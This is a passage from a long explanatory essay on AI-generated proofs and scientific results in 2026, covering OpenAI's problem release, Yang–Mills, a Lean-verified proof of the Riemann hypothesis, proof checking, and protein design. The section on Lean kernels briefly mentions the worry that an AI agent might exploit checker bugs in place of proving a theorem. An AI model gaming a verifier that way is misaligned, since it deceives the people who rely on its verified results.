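This figure may be too high because some families contain only progress on a problem, not a solution. One proves the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium problem, only for a special class of shapes. OpenAI has also said that results without Lean code may contain errors. Counting only the 127 problems that came with Lean code on 6 October would give about 3 per cent.

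The figure may be too low because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may also have solved less significant problems that OpenAI left out. The average published result took only about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of OpenAI's chatbot, and more computing power might have produced more solutions.

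More seriously, OpenAI has released no data on the failures, so nobody outside the company knows which problems the model failed to solve, whether they cluster in particular fields, or whether they needed a different kind of idea from the ones it solved. Nor do we know whether the model reported that it had failed on the other 3,600 or so problems or produced confident but wrong proofs. If it reported its failures, a mathematician could rely on the proofs it presented as correct, but if it produced thousands of wrong proofs, somebody had to find the correct ones, and the 9 per cent would partly measure the work of finding them.

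Anthropic has published a record of one of its own attempts, a 54-hour session on the Riemann hypothesis. One person talked to a coordinating AI, which passed the mathematics on to other copies of the model. The coordinator usually told each copy to test its ideas on functions that resemble the Riemann zeta function but for which the hypothesis is known to be false, because any argument that also worked for those functions had to contain a mistake. Unlike OpenAI's release, the record describes what the copies tried as well as what they claimed.

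OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an instruction telling the model to resolve each problem fully even if it was open. But OpenAI didn't publish its full prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT commented that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results (reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

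The release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, according to a ranking cited by Mowshowitz. It includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Another paper describes a way to multiply large tables of numbers in fewer steps. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps with the school method and about n^2.25 with the new one, though nobody has yet found a practical case in which the new method is quicker. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who signed the open letter and sits on the advisory group, says that a problem's importance depends on the new research it leads to, which will take years to judge.

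### The existence half of Yang–Mills

Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for decades, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. Mathematicians want to know whether the theory is well defined. The usual way to define it is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, on which every calculation makes sense, then make the grid finer and finer. To prove that the theory is well defined, someone has to show that its predictions approach fixed values as the spacing shrinks to zero and the grid grows to fill all of space.

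OpenAI's model produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September, according to a company statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on Peter Woit's blog. A Lean version followed on 16 October. The company announced the result on 26 October but kept the proof private. It gave the material to five physicists led by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. The mathematicians on the advisory group called for the material to be released immediately.

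Mint reports that the five physicists checked whether the Lean code stated the right theorem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the code, which is about a million lines long. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page manuscript, which they released after more criticism.

Alpöge was again working on the same problem, this time with Ethan Sussman. They have posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on a three-dimensional version of the theory. They say they also have an existence proof in four dimensions, but its tens of thousands of pages have not been checked.

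The disagreement is now mainly about what the proof achieves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that it establishes only what mathematicians call weak existence. A proof of this kind shows that some sequence of ever finer grids converges to some limit, but reveals little about the limit. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes such proofs unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. OpenAI's proof doesn't address the mass gap. Jaffe is one of the five physicists who accepted the proof, and Witten calls it a "very important milestone", so both men seem to value the result more than Woit does. But a milestone need not meet the conditions for a prize, and Woit has a strong case based on the wording of the rule.

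He has an even stronger case against OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he points out that the construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. He also sees few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

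The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. It also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about all of them. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and looked at where it equals zero. Its zeros are the negative even numbers and infinitely many other points, whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. He guessed that those real parts are all exactly 1/2.

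The zeros limit how wrong a standard estimate of the number of primes can be. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most roughly 10^12, ignoring slowly growing factors. A zero with a larger real part would allow a larger error.

Until October mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, because the zero-free region they had proved became ever thinner as the imaginary part increased. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8, a result often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It reduces the possible error at 10^24 to roughly 10^21, still a billion times what the full hypothesis allows. The proof was one of the few results that hadn't come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper to make it readable. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers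 University wrote that a human who had done it would have received an "instant Fields Medal".

Anthropic's model also worked on the zeta function. Claude (2026), a paper dated 10 August about zeros with a real part of 1/2, lists the model as the author of the argument. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman took responsibility for communicating it.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website and released 17 million lines of Lean code with it. He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note includes a timeline that starts with a related announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends 41 days later. Alpöge seems to have built on work that OpenAI, his employer's main rival, had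 just made public.

He describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. The counterpart deals with equations such as y² = x³ + 1 in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 on reaching a prime p. The equation has about p solutions, and the counterpart limits the error in this estimate to a fixed multiple of √p.

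Stepanov's method works roughly like this:

1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Make sure that each of these zeros has a high multiplicity, m. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros if each counts as many times as its multiplicity. The equation therefore has at most D/m solutions.
4. Choose m to be about √p, and D so that D/m is close to p. The limit on the number of solutions is then as tight as the counterpart requires. A companion argument shows that there can't be many fewer.

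The second step relies on calculus. To check that a zero has multiplicity 3, you differentiate the polynomial twice and see whether both derivatives are also zero there. This has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because nobody has a comparable way to differentiate the number 12. Mathematicians have known Stepanov's proof for more than fifty years but have not been able to carry it over to the primes.

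Alpöge replaces multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another automorphic form with different symmetries. Each lift plays a role similar to that of one extra degree of multiplicity. Alpöge writes that he had found a simple setting in which two different ideas worked together, and then steered the project to the corresponding situation for the primes. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me".

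His main example is the length of the chain. Claude suggested using √X lifts to deal with the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. He expected this length to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added that it could hardly have been anything else. The multiplicity in Stepanov's proof is also about the square root of the number that sets the size of the problem.

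This account may be wrong in places. Alpöge says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, that he relied on a machine-written summary, and that his description "might make zero sense". We also have only his word for who thought of what. Anthropic went public that same week, which gave it a reason to want a good story about Claude, though Alpöge says a cynical reading of the timing is false.

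The theorem doesn't depend on his account. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the hypothesis, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a larger family of functions. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford calls it "vastly more important". Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* cites a report by Sutherland that two independently written programs accepted Alpöge's code.

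Alpöge hasn't published a version for people to read. He said Claude's draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it may not be exact. He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether he can have the million dollars. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In any case, International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and then at least two years must pass. The institute therefore can't award the prize before the end of 2028.

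### Masullo's manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been trying to prove the generalised hypothesis for almost 12 years without using AI. He aimed at an even larger family of functions than Alpöge. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and the two had planned to spend another year on it. Conrad said they published early because silence would have encouraged the belief that human creativity now needs AI.

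The draft isn't a finished proof. Rzeczpospolita found a note on page 522 in which Masullo reminds himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. He gave no opinion on whether the strategy was sound.

If Masullo can repair the proof, he will have shown that one person with enough patience could prove the Riemann hypothesis. We would learn very little from his failure, because another person might still succeed.

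### Problems people couldn't solve, or hadn't yet

None of these five cases gives much reason to think the problem was beyond human ability, and some suggest the opposite. Witten remarked that ten people like Tadeusz Balaban would have finished the existence half of Yang–Mills by the 1990s. Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle, but the work was very complicated and too few people wanted to do it. A company can avoid that shortage by running as many AI agents as it can pay for.

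The quasi-Riemann proof looks similar. Keating told Hindustan Times that it uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Mental capacity could mean a limit on how much one person can hold in mind. But if the ideas were already familiar, people had the concepts they needed, and the philosophers' idea of cognitive closure doesn't apply.

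The October release as a whole suggests that many open problems were less difficult than their age implied. A problem can stay open for fifty years because generations of brilliant people have failed to solve it, or because very few people have tried. Nobody can convert three hours of computing into an equivalent amount of human thought. But the model solved hundreds of problems with that much computing each, so a good share of them probably needed only serious attention from someone with broad knowledge.

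Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a conceptual breakthrough. Number theorists have known about the problem since 1859. In March, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. At first glance, Keating sees "completely different ingredients" in this proof from those in the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

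Even a new idea would not be evidence of cognitive closure, since people have new ideas too. Alpöge's description, if it is right, fits Tao's second possibility. The proof combines Stepanov's method and theta lifts, both human inventions, in a way nobody had managed before. Although the problem was open for 167 years, many experts saw no path to a solution and spent little time on it. Mathematicians would probably have solved it eventually, perhaps after another century. The proof is therefore a striking example of a machine solving a problem that humans had not yet solved, and possibly could not have solved in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

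It is unclear how far this carries over to the rest of science. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a model can make thousands of attempts and a computer can reject the wrong ones. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. In a comment below his post on the Yang–Mills manuscript, Woit draws the same distinction between mathematics and fundamental physics. He writes that when a long AI-generated paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, a mathematician knows it contains something worth digging for. A proposed theory of quantum gravity comes with no such guarantee, and he warns that language models are extremely good at producing work that looks valuable when it isn't.

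## Whether a proof that nobody understands solves the mystery

For most of mathematical history, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, so people convinced that a theorem was true usually also knew why. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean lets people confirm that a theorem is true without knowing why. The Riemann proof is the most extreme example so far, because dozens of people have confirmed it by computer and nobody can explain it from beginning to end. Whether that counts as solving the mystery depends on what the computer check guarantees and on what mathematicians wanted from a proof.

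### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a precise specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. For example, to prove that every even number has some property, you build a function that takes any even number and returns evidence that the number has that property. Building such objects by hand would be extremely slow, so mathematicians and AI models write short commands, such as to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and Lean turns these into the full object.

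That software is large and may contain mistakes, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because a small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The result is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

The kernel could have bugs too, so programmers have written versions of it in other programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times explains. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a checker written in Lean itself. The checker runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel and can check all of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that most Lean proofs build on.

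These extra checkers became more important in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people also worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. He nevertheless built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The guarantee relies on set theory being consistent, as does most of mathematics.

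A kernel can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. If someone defines "prime" wrongly, Lean can certify a valid theorem about the wrong numbers. The zeta function shows how easily a definition can go wrong. Its sum grows without limit at s = 1, so the function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns one by convention, and the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis has to exclude that point. People have to read the definitions to check such details.

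### The four criteria

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's release consists of 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged it by four criteria from a Xena Project blog post published eight days before the release.

1. **The formal statement is correct.** Alpöge didn't write his own version of the hypothesis. He used the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
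2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and they all got the same file of raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** A file could display the right words while changing what they mean. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the hypothesis and relying only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
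4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the raw proof, including con-leche. They worked on a file of inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Maier adds that a search found no uses of "sorry", the word that lets an author leave a gap in a Lean proof, and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The two accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the raw proof. The communities' statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had, but Maier writes that its run over the full file was still going the next morning, though it had already accepted every module separately. The discrepancy matters little because four independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof by then. For the theorem to be false, all four must have missed the same error.

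### What a verdict is worth

Nobody can yet turn this certainty into an explanation. Alpöge withheld the prose version, and a reader would need almost seven years to read its 250,000 pages at 100 pages a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says mathematicians know the proof is correct but not what it is. The physicists who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof were in a similar position with its 1,147-page manuscript. A readable paper doesn't always help either, since the paper on Navier–Stokes seems to contain a different proof from the one Lean checked.

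How much people learn from being told only "true" or "false" depends on what they believed before. Most experts thought the exponential time hypothesis was true, so learning that it was false was a shock even without an explanation. But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes, so they learned little from the verdict. They had mainly wanted to know why the zeros line up, and nobody has yet learned that from the Lean code.

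Even so, knowing that the hypothesis is true is immediately useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", so the conclusions of all these results are now proved too.

The generalised hypothesis has similar consequences, including a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Eric Bach later made more precise. To find out whether a large number n is prime, a computer runs a quick check with each whole number up to 2(ln n)². If n isn't prime, at least one of the checks will reveal it, provided that the generalised hypothesis holds for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. A 300-digit number requires about 950,000 checks.

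Alpöge's code includes this version of the hypothesis, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland's checks at MIT covered it. Programmers can therefore rely on Miller's test without knowing what a theta lift is. The practical gain is small because other guaranteed tests already existed.

### From a machine's proof to a readable one

The lack of an explanation may be temporary. OpenAI's October release included a proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* don't exist. These would be real numbers very close to 1 where certain relatives of the zeta function equal zero. Such a zero would badly disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out.

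Over the next month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians posted one simpler version of the proof after another. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a version that Terence Tao called "particularly elegant". Green had worked it out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Three others then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine his version, and one of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, got it down to three pages. Barreto said the proof became shorter because he had been trying to use more elementary methods.

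That second remark matters because a short proof can still be hard to follow if it relies on difficult theorems from elsewhere. More people can follow a proof that is also more elementary. The speed also suggests that the original proof was hard to read because of how the model wrote it, not because its ideas were beyond people.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

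The Riemann proof is thousands of times longer, but it may shrink too. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who expects that it "will be massively simplified, likely immediately". Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and that the shorter version also passes Lean's checks.

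If that's right, more than 99 per cent of the original code was unnecessary. But Datta doesn't name the team, and he credits Riemann with the generalised hypothesis, which came later, so the figure needs confirmation from the team's members. Even 76,000 lines would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page, and Lean code is much harder to read than prose.

People have also begun to write explanations. Unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof by 22 November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that other groups began producing explanatory documents with AI agents within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release. An explanation written from the code should be less likely to describe a different proof, but someone still has to check it against the code.

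### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have dealt with an opaque proof before. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that they are.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that it cannot contain any of them, because if it did, a smaller map would also need five colours. So no map needs five colours.

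Many mathematicians were uneasy because no person could check all the cases by hand. Formal verification removed most of the doubt about whether the proof was correct, but not until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. With the Riemann proof, by contrast, the formal version came first.

The four-colour proof has become simpler over time, though much less so than the Landau–Siegel one. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements, which still required a computer. People can explain why the method works, but many find the proof unsatisfying because it gives no simple reason why the number should be four, though such a reason may not exist.

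Mathematicians now treat the four-colour theorem as settled, although decades of simplification haven't produced a proof that a person could check unaided. But Appel and Haken understood their whole plan and left only the repetitive part to the computer, whereas nobody has yet set out the full plan of the Riemann proof. If that proof is long because it is clumsily written, it could shrink far more than the four-colour proof did. If it is long because it has an enormous number of separate cases, mathematicians may have to accept a proof that they can only partly follow.

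### Whether a verified answer is enough

The Fields medallists argue in their open letter of 11 September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the 25 original signatories wrote the letter after a week of discussion, without wider consultation, because they thought the matter was urgent.

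Winners of top maths prizes warn that producing true-or-false statements faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground", according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. They argue that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and pass them on. These processes "invariably take time and are based on human interaction", they say in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

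Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that a lack of understanding is a problem for people who only want to use mathematics, as well as for mathematicians. He says they can't just ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what they need.

Miller's test supports both sides. A programmer can use the test without understanding why the generalised hypothesis is true, but Miller had to understand a great deal of number theory to see that a statement about zeros would guarantee a test for primes. So unexplained truths could help a great deal with questions people already know how to ask, but much less with finding new ones.

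Not every mathematician puts understanding first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks the letter comes close to presenting the first attitude as the right one, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong. But he agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and got nowhere, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

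Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives a stronger defence of the bare answer in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He writes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore sees verified machine proofs as an addition to the toolkit, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury".

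No single person has to understand a whole proof. But each part of the classification of finite simple groups made sense to at least the person who wrote it, whereas a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have long stretches that no human has ever read.

The choice of standard also affects step 5 of the argument, that machines could solve problems humans cannot. If a problem counts as solved only when humans understand the answer, then by definition no machine, however intelligent, could solve a problem that is cognitively closed to us. It is clearer to treat a correct answer and a human explanation as separate goals. The Riemann proof achieves the first goal, and people are only starting on the second.

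### Whether machines can teach their ideas

The medallists' letter gives mathematicians the job of turning AI's results into understanding, but AI might be able to do much of that work too. In the second response on Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without becoming good at explaining them. Kerr's conversations suggest that AI can already help specialists.

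Explanations are harder to check than proofs because no program can verify them the way a proof assistant's kernel verifies a formal proof. A wrong explanation can be fluent and feel enlightening, so a better test is whether people can do something new after hearing it.

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues ran a test of this kind with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

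They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. It was novel if it was more useful for describing AlphaZero's games than games between people.

In the first phase, four leading grandmasters each tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's choices for a set of positions, with no explanation in words. In the third, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the third phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

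With so few positions, a 6-point improvement is one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier positions. It is still encouraging that some of the best players in the world seem to have learned something from a machine that was not taught by them. But the filter removed every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people would never pick up. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters could put the concepts into words, which a mathematician would expect from an explanation.

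### Theories that no kernel can certify

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its axioms. That is enough in mathematics because people choose the axioms. But physics starts from guesses about the world, and logic alone cannot show that those guesses are true.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, for example, Woit suspects that one of the theories in OpenAI's announcement is a simple version of SU(5), a proposal that unites three of the fundamental forces. Even if the mathematics is perfect, he says, the theory disagrees with experiment. It predicts that protons decay faster than experiments allow.

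Conversely, physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory without waiting for a proof that it was well defined. Edward Witten thinks OpenAI's existence proof is unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Suppose an AI system produced a theory of dark matter that nobody understood. Astronomers could test only some of its predictions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cover infinitely many zeros, but a theory that fits 10,000 galaxies might still fail on the next one. Scientists who understand why a theory works can often tell where it is likely to fail, but without that understanding they can rely only on its past successes.

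Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, and used this cycle to predict them without knowing what caused it. The method worked well, but each series of eclipses ends after 12 to 15 centuries, which they could not have learned from the cycle alone. The modern theory of the Moon's orbit explains why the cycle works and predicts when each series will end.

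## AI in the experimental sciences, and where experiments set the pace

Researchers have to test a claim about an enzyme or a drug by experiment, which can take weeks or years, whereas a computer can check a Lean proof without any experiment. AI has still produced important results in the experimental sciences, most famously AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. How much machines smarter than humans could speed up these sciences depends largely on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

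### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape is much harder. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals. For about fifty years researchers tried to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

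In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 came close to doing this. At CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published, its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. The next-best team's error was almost three times as large. AlphaFold works roughly like this:

1. It searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
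2. It looks for positions that change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it, so positions that change together are probably neighbours.
3. It fills in a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing where they seem to lie relative to each other, and revises the entries until they agree. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
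4. It places each amino acid in space to match the table, then feeds the result back through the network several times.
5. It gives each amino acid a score for how confident it is in the position.

AlphaFold's network learned its own rules for judging which amino acids are neighbours from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised collection of data.

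By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories were adding fewer than 15,000 structures a year to the archive, and at that rate they would have needed over 13,000 years to produce as many. AlphaFold therefore did something people could not have done with the time and staff available, but it learned from examples that people had spent half a century collecting.

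AlphaFold also left a good deal unsolved. It predicts a protein's finished shape but not the path by which the chain folds. Many proteins change shape as they work, and the program usually gives only one of the shapes. Others have long stretches with no fixed shape, which is one reason it gave confident predictions for only 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. It is also unreliable on the effect of a single mutation, because it depends so heavily on data from related proteins. When Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data in 2023, they found errors even in some parts with high confidence scores, and they recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

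AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Other researchers did the reverse, choosing a task and then designing a protein to do it. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this kind of work, and AlphaFold's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half.

### Protein designs that laboratories tested

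Some of the best-tested results of 2026 are in protein design. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and a *binder* is a small protein that does the same. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) described two Claude models' attempt to design binders for 15 target proteins with almost no human help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

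Between 23 and 35 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the model and the set-up, while Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 per cent. That comparison is rough because the usual rate comes from a public database with a different mix of targets, and Claude's success rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent depending on the target. A fairer comparison is with Adaptyv's competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, where 3.7 per cent of the entries worked. For the same protein, 40 per cent of Claude's designs worked, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

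Claude relied on specialist design programs that biologists already use and on a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (more than 20,000 words) explaining how to design proteins. It failed completely on maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible molecule whose smooth surface gives a binder few places to attach. The stronger of the two models also failed on TNFα, an important drug target, while the weaker one succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

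Still, laboratories outside the company tested the designs, and many earlier claims about AI in science lacked this kind of evidence. But the tests showed only that the proteins bind. Anthropic points out that a good binder is just the first step towards a drug, and that this type of protein isn't a standard form of medicine.

### A proof about jammed grains

One of the clearest physics results of 2026 needed no experiment. If you pack hard spheres more and more tightly, they eventually jam into a rigid pile. Near that point, quantities such as the number of very small gaps between spheres follow power laws, and physicists want to know the exponents. In 2014,3Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi helped develop a theory of jamming for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the calculations are easier.

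Two exponents in the theory, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, add up to 1 to as many digits as anyone has calculated, but the physicists couldn't prove that the sum is exactly 1. If it is, the theory yields a relation between the sizes of the gaps and the forces between the spheres. Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had derived the same relation from the idea that a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable. A proof would therefore show that two separate accounts of "only just stable" agree within the theory.

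Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, give a proof that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 "essentially derived" by itself. The theory includes a function p, which is always positive, and a function f, which goes from 1 to 0 and stays between them. The main trick is to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and add up the result over all values. After some cancellation, this gives

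c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where c is a third exponent and D, N and K are totals calculated from f and p. The physicists already knew from a stability condition that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. K is positive, because p, f and 1 − f are all positive somewhere together and never negative. The only way to make the right side zero is for a + b to equal 1.

The conversation took 40 prompts. Most of the early work was numerical, and the physicists asked for a proof only at the end. They found inconsistencies in the first version, which the model corrected. They published the full conversations, so other people can judge how much the model contributed. This is impossible for most of the mathematical results that companies announced in 2026.

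Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, notes that the solution didn't involve a radical new theory. Once someone has chosen f(1 − f), a specialist can follow the rest, so the problem was clearly within human reach. The proof assumes parts of the 2014 theory and can't show that real grains obey it. To show that, physicists need measurements and simulations of spheres in ordinary space.

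### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

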